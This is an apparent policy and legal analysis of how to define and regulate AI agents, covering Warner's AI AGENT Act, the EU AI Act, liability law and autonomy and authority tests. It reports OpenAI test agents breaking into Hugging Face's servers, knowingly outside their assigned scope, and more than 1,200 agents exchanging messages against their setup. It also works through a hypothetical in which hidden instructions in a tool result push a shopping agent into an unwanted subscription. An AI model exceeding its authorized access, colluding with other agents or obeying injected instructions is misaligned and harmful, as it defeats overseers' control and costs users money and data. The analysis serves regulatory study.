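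That description does not appear in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, which defines only a "custodial user agent". This is software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, within limits and in a way they can revoke. The definition mentions neither autonomy nor artificial intelligence and relies on the user's permission instead. This suits a bill about access to shopping sites and social networks, since a shop mostly needs to know whether the customer sent the software. But it would not work as a general definition, because it leaves out any agent that acts without a user's authorization. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

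The EU AI Act defines an "AI system" but has no separate term for an agent. Under Article 3(1), an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "infers" from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its environment. The autonomy requirement excludes very little. According to the July 2025 *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, a system is independent enough even if a person must type in every input, provided nobody specifies its exact output. The requirement to infer is more important because it separates AI from software that only follows rules people wrote.

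In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission notes broad agreement that an agent must be able to carry out actions that may affect its environment. It concludes that the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents. They do cover agents, but they also cover every chatbot, so a legislator who wanted a rule for agents alone could not use Article 3(1) to define what the rule covers.

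Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) comes closer to a definition in its guide for businesses, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It acknowledges that there is no consensus, but says agents usually have "some degree" of independence in planning, deciding and acting, "over multiple steps", to achieve a goal set by the user. Requiring multiple steps excludes a program that answers once and stops. Companies are free to ignore the guide, so it can use words like "usually", which would be too vague for a statute that imposes fines.

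Osmond and Jego propose their own definition, drawn from the technical documentation of six AI companies. They define an agent as a system that pursues defined goals by planning and executing actions in several steps, with access to tools, external systems and other agents, and with "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". Tool access is a useful addition because an inspector can check for it. "Minimal" is harder to check. A coding agent that asks for approval three times in 200 steps probably needs only minimal intervention, but it is unclear whether one that asks 40 times does. A company could keep adding approval prompts until its product was no longer legally an agent.

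Their definition also describes an agent as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". That fits a product that works properly, but it would create a loophole in a statute. Read literally, it would mean that an agent that broke through its guardrails no longer counted as an agent, just when the law was most relevant.

The word "goal" causes a similar problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep a website running, and the agent decides that it needs the administrator's password. Nobody defined getting the password as a goal. A court could treat it as a step toward the goal the user set, which seems right, but that argument gets weaker as the agent's behavior moves further from the request. The EU's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" is safer, because the Commission explains that an implicit objective can be deduced from a system's behavior and may come from the training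 data.

Some official definitions are too narrow, probably unintentionally. Osmond and Jego point to guidance from New South Wales in which an agent adapts continuously through learning. Most agents in use run on a model whose parameters stay fixed. When they appear to learn, it is usually because the harness saves notes and adds them to the model's next input. Read strictly, the guidance would exclude most of the agents it is meant to cover. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, which would leave out a single agent with full control of a company's database.

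### Degrees of autonomy

If the shop owner's agent needs 200 steps to repair the web orders, she could approve every step, only the dozen that change a file, only the final restart of the server, or none. The agent's autonomy would be very different in each case, even with the same model and tools. Her instructions matter too, because an agent following a detailed checklist makes fewer decisions than one told to use its own judgment, even if nobody approves any steps in either case.

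Osmond and Jego object to this way of thinking. They regard autonomy as a matter of structure, and call it a fallacy to put a chatbot and an agent on a single scale of human presence. On their account, a chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects the model to a harness that runs it in a loop. This is a real dividing line and fairly easy to check. But the shop owner's four arrangements all have the same loop, and the risk clearly differs between them. Osmond and Jego's own phrase "minimal human intervention" is also a matter of degree. A legislator could reasonably use the loop to decide whether something is an agent, and degrees of autonomy to decide how strict the rules should be.

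The best-known scale for this comes from Kevin Feng and colleagues in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in July 2025. Its five levels depend on the role left to the user:

- As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps when asked.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
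- As a consultant, the user gives advice and states preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user is asked only about risky steps or when the agent gets stuck.
- As an observer, the user watches and can stop the agent, but has no other part in the work.

IMDA uses a four-level version that leaves out the consultant. At the lowest level, a person reviews and approves every action, and at the highest, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

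An advantage of a scale based on the user's role is that companies can choose a level when they design a product. A developer can sell access to a very capable model and still require users to approve each payment. The scale doesn't measure how capable the model is, so nobody needs to determine that first.

A user's actual role may differ from her formal one. If the shop owner approves 200 requests in ten minutes, she spends three seconds on each, so she can't have read much of what she approved, even though she is formally in complete control. IMDA's framework recommends that companies monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, and a law based on levels would need similar records. Many users will also get tired of the prompts and choose "always allow" if the software offers it, which raises the agent's level in the middle of a job. The level therefore depends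 on how the product is being used, and a level assigned to the product itself would soon be wrong.

Legislators also have to choose the level at which the rules begin to apply. Osmond and Jego, discussing a different scale, warn that starting at level 4 would create a safe harbor for level 3 agents that already plan, use tools and act over several steps. Companies would then have a good reason to design for level 3.

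Autonomy is also only one of the things that make an agent risky. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), describe agents along four dimensions:

- Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction.
- Efficacy is how much it can affect its environment.
- Goal complexity is how difficult its goals are and how many smaller goals they involve.
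- Generality is the range of tasks and settings it can handle.

A driverless taxi has a lot of autonomy and efficacy but almost no generality, because it only drives. A chatbot without tools can discuss almost anything, so it has a lot of generality, but it has little autonomy and little direct effect on the world.

An experiment described in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) shows why it helps to consider the dimensions separately. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. In the first month the agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version later did well in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The agent had a lot of autonomy but poor business judgment. The damage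 was small because its efficacy was low, as it controlled only one vending machine. If the same agent had bought stock for 500 shops and made the same mistakes in each, it would have lost more than $500,000, even with the same model and the same level of supervision.

Four dimensions are too many for a coverage test, though. If each had five grades, there would be 625 possible profiles, and the legislature would have to say which ones the law covers. The dimensions are more useful for choosing what to regulate, and efficacy is the easiest for regulators to turn into a rule.

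### Authority as a coverage test

In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organizations adopt AI, proposes that Congress tie safeguards to what an agent is allowed to do, such as log in to other systems, run code, install software or spend money. His main argument is that "authority is easier to observe" than intelligence. Regulators can determine whether a system has access to a protected database, but they can argue for years about whether a model has reached human-level intelligence.

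Classifying agents by their authority is very useful because an inspector can read an agent's permissions from its settings without measuring its abilities. It also helps identify risks that compute thresholds miss. Osmond and Jego note that one of the world's best models has no agency if it only writes text, whereas a smaller, older model that can change a live database has a great deal.

IMDA's framework, which treats authority and autonomy as separate things, shows what such a test might look at. It asks whether an agent can reach only an isolated environment, the organization's own systems, or outside services as well, and whether it can only read information or also change it. An invented rule could turn this into a coverage test:

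> An AI system is covered if it can change another organization's records, run code outside an isolated environment, or spend more than $1,000 a day, without a person approving each action.

This rule would cover a small company that connects a cheap model to its customers' accounts, but not a law firm that uses the newest frontier model to summarize documents. The words "a day" matter because, if the limit were $1,000 per purchase instead, an agent could make 40 purchases of $900 overnight, spending $36,000, and stay outside the rule.

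However, an agent's permissions can change during use. A coding agent might start on Monday with permission to read files on a test server. On Tuesday an engineer gives it the password to the live system to fix an urgent fault, and nobody remembers to revoke that access. If the company had accurately described the agent's authority to a regulator on Monday, the description would have been out of date a day later. Warner's draft addresses a small part of this problem by calling for technical standards for notifying a platform immediately when a user has withdrawn an agent's permission. A rule based on authority has to apply to the permissions an agent currently has, so somebody must keep a record of them.

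Permissions can also combine to give an agent access that a list of them does not show. An agent that is allowed to read a user's email and open web pages, but not to use her bank account, may still be able to get into the account if the bank sends password resets by email. IMDA points out that a "computer use" agent, which works through an ordinary screen and browser, can do anything that a person could do with them. An inspector would learn very little about what such an agent can do from its list of tools, which has only one entry.

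Agents that obtain access nobody gave them are the hardest to classify. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been granted any authority over another company's servers, so a test based on granted permissions would have put them in the lightest category on the night of the attack.

Osmond and Jego claimed in March that an agent's behavior is "strictly bounded" by its instructions, tool permissions and programming, and that if it goes further, the developer failed to build proper access controls. That may be the right way to assign blame, but instructions are only text that the model takes into account. In Tsipursky's account of the investigation, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned scope and carried it out anyway.

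A regulator could define authority as everything an agent is technically able to do, whether or not anybody permitted it. That definition would have covered the agents at OpenAI. But the regulator would then have to assess how good an agent is at breaking out, so the definition would again depend on capability. Tsipursky seems to accept this, because he also wants independent evaluators to test whether agents seek greater privileges. His argument is strongest for ordinary businesses that use agents to handle orders, payroll or customer records. It is weaker for a frontier laboratory testing how well its newest model can attack other computers, because the list of permissions is a poor guide to what that agent can do.

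### The problem of the unit

A law on agents also has to define what the agent is. It could be the model, the software around it (the harness), one running copy with its own task and permissions (an instance), or a group of instances that work together. Suppose one company trains a model, another builds a harness for it, and a chain of clinics uses the result to run 300 agents that book appointments and order supplies.

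A law that regulates the model affects every product built on it, but doesn't cover the permissions that the clinics set. The company that built the harness has more influence over those permissions because it decides which tools come with the product and which actions need approval by default, though the clinics can change those defaults. Osmond and Jego give the example of a business that takes an open-weight model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They argue that the business has fundamentally altered what the system can do, and that the EU's distinction between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it doesn't clearly settle who is responsible for the result.

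The instance is the most accurate unit because it holds the actual permissions, but it is also the least practical. An instance may exist for four minutes, and a busy company could start 10,000 in a day. A regulator could require a log of what each one did, but could hardly register them one by one.

Looking at instances separately can also hide the risk. At the clinics, one agent might be able to read patient files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Each looks fairly safe alone, but if they can pass information to each other, together they can send a patient's file to a stranger. IMDA lists separate permissions as an advantage of using several agents, since each gets only the tools it needs. Separate permissions often do help with honest mistakes, but the advantage depends on controlling what the agents pass to one another. Spending limits have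 the same weakness. If each of the 300 agents can spend $900 a day, none crosses the $1,000 threshold in the invented rule, but together they can spend $270,000 a day.

For spending, the solution is to add up the limits of all the agents that one organization runs. This works for the clinics because a single company is in charge. It would not work for agents that belong to hundreds of different customers and influence one another on a marketplace, because no single organization could report the total.

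It can also be hard to tell which agents belong to a group. In IMDA's "supervisor" arrangement, one agent gives tasks to the others, so the group has an obvious center and a list of members. In a "swarm", agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. The July attack was less clear-cut than either, because more than 1,200 agents exchanged messages although they were not supposed to communicate. A law that covered only groups designed to work together would not have applied to this group.

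Gardhouse and colleagues criticize a broader approach that they call artifact-centric regulation. They argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundary can be drawn when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company's role is clear. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. This is a good reason not to base the whole law on one unit of regulation, but not much of a reason to abandon units, since someone must still be liable for fines. Lawmakers could assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant matter, so that the developer tests the model, the maker of the harness chooses safe defaults, and the organization that runs the agents answers for their permissions and combined effects. Responsibility would be harder to assign when one party changes something that another relied on.

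### Four systems and a script

The table applies three of the definitions to four systems. The memo summarizer receives a document, returns a summary and has no tools. The shopping agent finds running shoes and buys them for up to $150 without asking again. The coding agent can change a company's live website and customer database. In the last row, one company runs several hundred agents that divide a large software project among themselves. The final column shows what would matter under a test based on authority.

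| System | Warner's announcement | EU AI Act's "AI system" | Osmond and Jego | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo summarizer | Doubtful; depends on whether writing a summary is an "action" | Covered | Not covered; it has no tools and takes one step | Reads one document |
| Shopping agent | Covered | Covered | Covered | One shop account and $150 |
| Coding agent with production access | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless people approve many of its steps | Can change or delete live records |
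| Several hundred cooperating agents | Each agent is covered; unclear whether the group is one system | Covered, singly or as one system | Each agent is covered, at least while it stays within its guardrails | Everything the agents can reach separately or together |

None of the three definitions distinguishes the shopping agent from the coding agent, although the first can waste $150 and the second can shut down a business. Only the authority column does. A law that used only these definitions would apply the same duties to both.

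They also differ on software that involves no AI. Suppose a bakery has a twenty-line script that checks the stock of flour every night and orders 200 kilograms when less than 50 kilograms are left. The script fits the description of an AI agent in Warner's announcement because it reads the stock level, decides whether to order and places the order according to preestablished rules, with the goal of never running out of flour. Including it would be a mistake, since the script can only do what its programmer wrote down.

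A press release has no legal force, but Warner's June draft could write a similar mistake into law. Its definition of a custodial user agent doesn't require any AI, and a person who runs such an agent only for himself also counts as its provider. A hobbyist whose script reorders his contact lenses through a large platform's interface for agents would therefore have to register with the Federal Trade Commission first. The bill's sponsors might argue that a badly written script can also misuse an account, but registration still seems a lot to require for a personal purchase.

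A test of authority that didn't mention AI would be worse. An ordinary payroll program pays out millions of dollars a month without anyone approving each transfer, so it would fall into the strictest category. The invented rule avoids this by starting with "an AI system", but then the law also needs to define AI.

The EU's definition gets the simple cases right. It excludes the flour script, because people wrote all the rules, and it also excludes a spreadsheet. The definition is less clear for more elaborate rules. The bakery's new script might combine 300 rules of thumb from its head baker to decide how much to buy and from whom. The Commission's guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, although those systems also used knowledge that human experts had encoded. The guidelines include search methods among the techniques of AI, yet they exclude a traditional chess program that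 searches through possible moves. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) describes the draft published in February 2025 as repeating and magnifying the Act's contradictions about rules written by people. The final version still contains both kinds of example. The guidelines are not binding, so the baker's lawyer could argue either way until the EU's Court of Justice decided the point.

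## How existing law already applies to agents

Companies that build or use AI agents already have to follow laws on product safety, contracts, consumer protection, negligence and computer crime. Most of these laws predate such agents. They work best when an injured person can identify the responsible company and prove what went wrong, and agents make both harder.

### Classification under the EU AI Act

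Suppose a software company buys access to a frontier model, adds a harness with tools for reading résumés, ranking applicants and sending email, and sells the agent to a supermarket chain. The EU AI Act has separate rules for the model and for the agent built on it.

The model's developer has the usual duties for general-purpose models, including giving the software company the information it needs. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that under the Code of Practice this includes testing the model when it is connected to tools. Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that adding a harness normally doesn't make the software company responsible for the model, because tools and prompts leave the model's parameters unchanged.

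The finished agent is an AI system. In November 2025 the European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky questioned whether the Act's definition covers an agent's autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition's list of outputs doesn't mention actions. Hacker and Holweg answer that the list only gives examples and that every action begins as text or numbers from the model. The European Commission agrees that agents are covered.

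The software company is the agent's provider, because it developed the agent and put it on the market. The supermarket is the deployer, because it uses the agent under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both. In guidelines published on 12 November, the Commission says that being a deployer depends on responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, and doesn't necessarily require technical control. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) cites the example of a company that hires an advertising agency but doesn't decide whether the agency uses AI, and so is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a supermarket that left all its hiring to a recruitment agency would probably not be the deployer of an agent the agency chose.

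The last step is to look at the agent's intended use. The Act bans a few uses, such as harmful manipulation. Among the systems it allows, high-risk ones face the strictest rules. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas. Employment is one of these areas, so the résumé agent is high-risk. Its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and the supermarket will have to monitor the agent's work.

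The table gives Hacker and Holweg's reading for four kinds of agents. The dates include the delays that took effect this year.

| Agent | Classification | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Books restaurant tables through their websites | Transparency duties only, and only if it talks directly with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk, because of the listed area | From 2 December 2027 |
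| Controls a safety component of a machine that needs outside certification | High-risk, because of product safety law | From 2 August 2028 |
| Writes and installs security updates on millions of laptops | In neither high-risk category | No high-risk duties |

The last row shows a weakness of sorting agents by use. A faulty update from this agent could disable more computers than most attackers could, but the Act treats the agent more leniently than one that ranks job applicants for a single supermarket.

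### Agents with no fixed purpose

If the supermarket had bought a general office assistant and told it to rank applicants, Article 25 would make the supermarket the provider of a high-risk system, because it had changed the assistant's purpose. That answers the question of responsibility that Osmond and Jego raised, but the supermarket may not be able to meet a provider's duties. For example, it would have to answer for the quality of training data that only the model's developer has.

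In April, Hacker and Holweg argued that the assistant's vendor would not have high-risk duties just because customers could use the product for hiring, since otherwise the rule in Article 25 would have no purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer will not protect a vendor whose other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

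This summer's amendments to Article 25 require the original provider to help a customer that becomes a provider in this way. It must supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so a vendor with a firm enough exclusion could avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. That seems fair to a supermarket that ignored its contract, but the job applicants might be ranked by a system that nobody had checked properly. Hacker and Holweg want model developers to have a duty to help as well.

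### The coordinating agent

Hacker and Holweg argue that when one agent directs several others, oversight should shift toward the layer that coordinates them, which programmers call orchestration. A mistake in that layer can spread to all the other agents, and testing each component alone does not show how they behave together. The agents being directed may also run on models too small for the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

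Their paper considers a new legal category for widely used "base agents". The company that assembled such an agent would have duties like those of a model developer, covering the safe use of tools, limits on autonomy and the effects of long chains of actions. But they see "no major urgency" for this reform, because most of the risk comes from the underlying model and other laws cover part of the rest. For now they mainly propose a fixed schedule for human oversight of high-risk agents, with minimum review intervals and written results.

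Inspecting the coordinator beforehand would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not set those agents up to work together.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that most agents share the same basic design, so the relevant rules depend on the field in which an agent works, the actions it takes and the people it affects. An agent that issues refunds comes under the transparency and data protection rules. If a company uses much the same software to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules and limits on automated decisions about people also apply. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can apply to a coding agent if its code goes into products. The provider's first task is therefore to list every external action the agent takes, and every data flow, connected system and affected group.

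This paper is less optimistic about compliance, and concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. Suppose the résumé agent keeps notes on which applicants managers liked. In January it ranks people mostly by experience, but by June its notes lead it to favor graduates of two universities. The law may require a new assessment after a substantial modification, but nobody has deliberately modified the agent, and the provider may not know when its behavior changed.

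Detailed logs would help, but the two papers disagree about them. Hacker and Holweg doubt that logging every step is sensible, partly because of the storage and energy it would take. That objection seems weak for text. If a 200-step job adds 5,000 characters per step, its log is about one megabyte. Running 10,000 such jobs a day produces about 10 gigabytes, and storing that costs well under a dollar a month. Their other objection, that a record of the steps may not explain the agent's decisions, is much stronger. Nannini and colleagues also want ordinary software outside the model to enforce limits on an agent's permissions, so that a spending limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

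Both papers are legal analysis, and the high-risk rules don't yet apply, so regulators have not enforced them against an agent.

### Responsibility in the United States

American law doesn't recognize AI agents as persons, so an agent can't be a defendant or owe damages. Responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent is also not an "agent" in the legal sense, which normally means a person who acts for another. Human agents generally need permission before delegating their authority. That rule doesn't govern software that starts 50 sub-agents, but the paper argues that the reason for it may apply even more strongly there, because nobody could review sub-agents created so quickly.

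When an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate agent. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but it follows the same principle that a company's software is not a separate actor.

California made part of that principle explicit in AB 316, a 2025 law that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that other defenses remain, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the break-in, OpenAI could not argue in its defense that its agents had decided on it themselves. Hugging Face would still have to establish a ground for liability, for example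 that OpenAI had carelessly missed the warning signs.

Criminal law depends more on human intent. A presidential executive order of June 2026 directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecutions for AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal or other unlawful purpose. The order creates no new crime. It fits a thief who sends an agent to steal customer records much better than a laboratory whose test agents escape and break into other systems, because in the laboratory's case a prosecutor might find nobody who intended the break-in.

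A recent civil case concerned who is accessing a computer when an agent acts for a user. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders. In March a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order never took effect. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. According to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the court called the agent "a tool, not a person" and held that the customers were accessing Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

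The ruling does not give users a general right to send agents to any website. The court relied partly on the fact that the agent's instructions passed through each customer's own device. A court could rule differently on an agent that connects to Amazon directly from its maker's servers. The decision also came at an early stage of the case and addressed only computer-fraud laws. Amazon can still bring contract and tort claims.

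### An unwanted purchase

Suppose a runner in California gives a shopping agent her store login and credit card, and lets it spend up to $150 per purchase on running shoes. The agent's maker built it on another developer's model and connected it to a third company's price-comparison tool. One of the tool's results contains hidden instructions for shopping software to choose the store's "club price". The agent signs her up to buy a $140 pair every month for a year. Each charge is within her limit, but the total is $1,680. She notices after the second charge.

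The store will probably argue that the runner has a contract. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid solely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The runner can answer that she authorized single purchases, not a subscription. But a person can be bound by apparent authority when her own words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that she gave permission. She gave the agent her login and card, and the store may not have known that software placed the order. If the store wrote the hidden text, its belief was hardly reasonable. If the tool's maker wrote it to earn a commission, the store may be innocent and she may have to pay. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says it is still uncertain how these doctrines will adapt to AI agents.

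The answer would also vary under European contract law, because member states have different rules on mistakes. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" of standard authority levels that other companies' software can read. The store's software could then have detected that this agent was authorized to make single purchases but not to start subscriptions. Limits that the runner had set privately would protect her only if the store knew or should have known about them. Hacker and Holweg would also bar agents from certain transactions, such as selling a company's core assets.

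Consumer law has a different problem, because the store may have displayed the subscription terms clearly, but only the agent loaded the page. In Europe a consumer can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but for regular deliveries the period starts with the first delivery, so the runner would probably have noticed the subscription too late.

The European Commission proposed rules for shopping agents on 11 November, in its draft Digital Fairness Act. Consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, it would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. This might not help the runner if only the maker of the comparison tool earned a commission. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) points out that the draft's ban on manipulative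 design does not mention merchants who manipulate the agent. It adds that national law would still decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction.

The runner could also claim that the agent was defective because it followed commands hidden in a search result, or that its maker failed to warn her. But product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and American courts generally reject such claims when the only loss is money. She would therefore have to rely mostly on her contract with the agent's maker, which may limit what the maker owes her. If AB 316 applied, the maker could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could blame the hidden text, or the runner for setting no total limit.

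All these claims depend on evidence she doesn't have. The agent's maker may have kept the order but not the tool's response. The tool's maker may have changed its results since then, and running the agent again might produce a different purchase. A signed digital record of her permissions, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* recommends, would show what she had allowed, but not whether the hidden text, the model or an instruction from the agent's maker caused the subscription.

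A developer could realistically give an agent its own instructions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer could configure a shopping agent to favor stores that share revenue with the developer, without the user seeing the instruction. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" because they influence an agent that is supposed to work for someone else. She wants courts to adapt the duty of loyalty to address them.

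### Whether existing law is enough

Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, and notes that medical malpractice cases already deal with similar problems of causation. Kolt (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work for AI systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Cullen O'Keefe and his coauthors would place legal duties directly on AI agents and have developers build agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions. That could improve the agents' design, but a company would still have to pay when an agent broke the law.

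Existing law sometimes acts before harm occurs, despite the common objection that it acts only afterward. Courts can issue orders before a trial, as the district judge did against Perplexity, and the possibility of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful. The EU's high-risk rules apply before a system is sold, although they don't start until December 2027 and would not cover the runner's shopping agent.

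Lawsuits are a weak deterrent when each loss is small. If 100,000 customers each lost $280 to the same hidden text, their losses would total $28 million, but few would hire a lawyer over $280. A class action or a regulator could combine the claims, provided someone noticed the pattern and the evidence still existed. Requiring companies to keep an agent's instructions, tool results and orders would help a great deal without creating a new kind of liability. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require records for some consumer agents.

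A company may be unable to pay for very large losses. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that can change its customers' databases, and the agent destroys records worth $50 million. The customers could recover at most 4 cents on the dollar. Because the start-up can't lose more than it has, liability gives it little more reason to prevent a $50 million loss than a $2 million one. Compulsory insurance or safety checks before use would address this better than another right to sue, but checks require inspectors. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

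## Rules proposed for agents themselves

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate software that shops, posts or manages accounts for consumers. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls it the first proposed federal law to deal with the power of agentic AI. S. 5051, the bill Warner introduced in July, may differ in detail from the June draft, but Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the bill matches the draft's main provisions.

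### The right to send an agent

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (June 2026) would give every user of a large online platform the right to appoint a "custodial user agent". The agent could make purchases, post content and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition covers consumer services in retail, communications and information, including personal finance and AI, so a popular chatbot might have to let other companies' agents use it.

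Platforms would have to maintain a separate interface for software agents and open it to them on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competitors functionally equivalent access. In Goodman's example, an Amazon customer could appoint another company's agent. If she chose Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to make Alexa serve her interests.

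The idea has a precedent in the Federal Communications Commission's 1968 decision to let customers connect their own devices to the telephone network. A market in equipment followed. Goodman also mentions a less encouraging precedent, the EU's Digital Markets Act, whose similar requirement has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. Unlike a telephone socket, which stays the same for decades, a platform's interface can change every month. The draft therefore bans changes that unreasonably undermine agents' access and requires advance notice of any change that affects them.

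A platform could still refuse an agent that failed its privacy and security standards. It would have to explain the refusal, report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days). The platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could appeal to the FTC, but the draft sets no deadline for a decision. If a platform refused a start-up's shopping agent in late November, the start-up could miss the whole Christmas season.

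### Registration

A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents used one of these interfaces. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, presents the requirement as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", which collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

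The FTC could accept a provider's own declaration that it meets the terms. The FTC or a recognized certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Read literally, the draft would let a provider that lied work in its customers' accounts for those 180 days before anybody had to examine its claims. A quick check of the provider's identity and security at the start would narrow this gap without making honest start-ups wait six months.

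Certification bodies would publish standards and inspect providers periodically. The law would presume that a certified provider complied unless the FTC showed otherwise. A certification body could not get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but it could get 30 percent from each of three, which would give it much the same reason to keep its clients happy as auditors of frontier developers have.

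The FTC could also remove a provider from the register, but CyberScoop notes that it could not bar platforms from using a provider that didn't meet the requirements. The draft lets platforms turn away an unregistered agent but doesn't require them to. An unregistered provider that kept using the interface would still be breaking the law, and the FTC could count each affected user as a separate violation.

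### Duties to the user

The duties resemble those of a lawyer or trustee. An agent would have to protect the user's data and use it only for the service she wanted, never for advertising or sale. It would have to act with the care of a prudent person and stay within her instructions and reasonable expectations. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with her express permission, and that agent would owe her the same duties. No contract or consent form could waive any of these duties.

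Suppose the runner's agent can buy the same shoes for $125 at one store, or for $140 at another that pays the agent's maker a $6 commission. Warner's office would allow commissions as long as the agent doesn't put the user's interests second, so the agent would have to choose the cheaper store. If the shoes differed slightly, a violation would be much harder to prove. Goodman points out that a plausible but mistaken guess about what a consumer wants may look much like self-dealing.

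The wording is also flawed because it forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but the $6 goes to the agent's maker. Most of the duties fall on the agent, which can't pay a fine. The provider's own duty is to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft holds it responsible for their violations only when they form a pattern. The FTC would presumably count the maker's profit as the agent's, but Congress could settle the matter by placing every duty directly on the provider.

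The draft doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes an honest mistake. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is told to "book a good hotel in New York" and chooses one much more expensive than the user expected. A working group of nine federal agencies would develop proposals to prevent harm from such mistakes.

### Agents the bill would miss

The bill covers only agents' dealings with large platforms. It might cover the clinics' ordering agents when they buy gloves from a large online store, but not when they change patient records on the clinics' own computers. Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* describes the draft as "not a general law governing all AI systems".

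The bill would not cover OpenAI's test agents, which broke into Hugging Face, because they were working for their developer, no user had appointed them, and they did not come in through an official interface. Warner nevertheless cited the attack when he introduced the bill. The attack is relevant to a similar danger. Once millions of agents hold the credentials for people's shop and bank accounts, an agent that goes wrong can do damage without breaking in anywhere.

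Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer. The National Security Agency would lead mandatory tests of frontier models before deployment, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). A public database would collect voluntary incident reports, and an advisory committee would develop practices for developers' own safety research. Those practices could cover the isolation of test agents, but they would be advisory.

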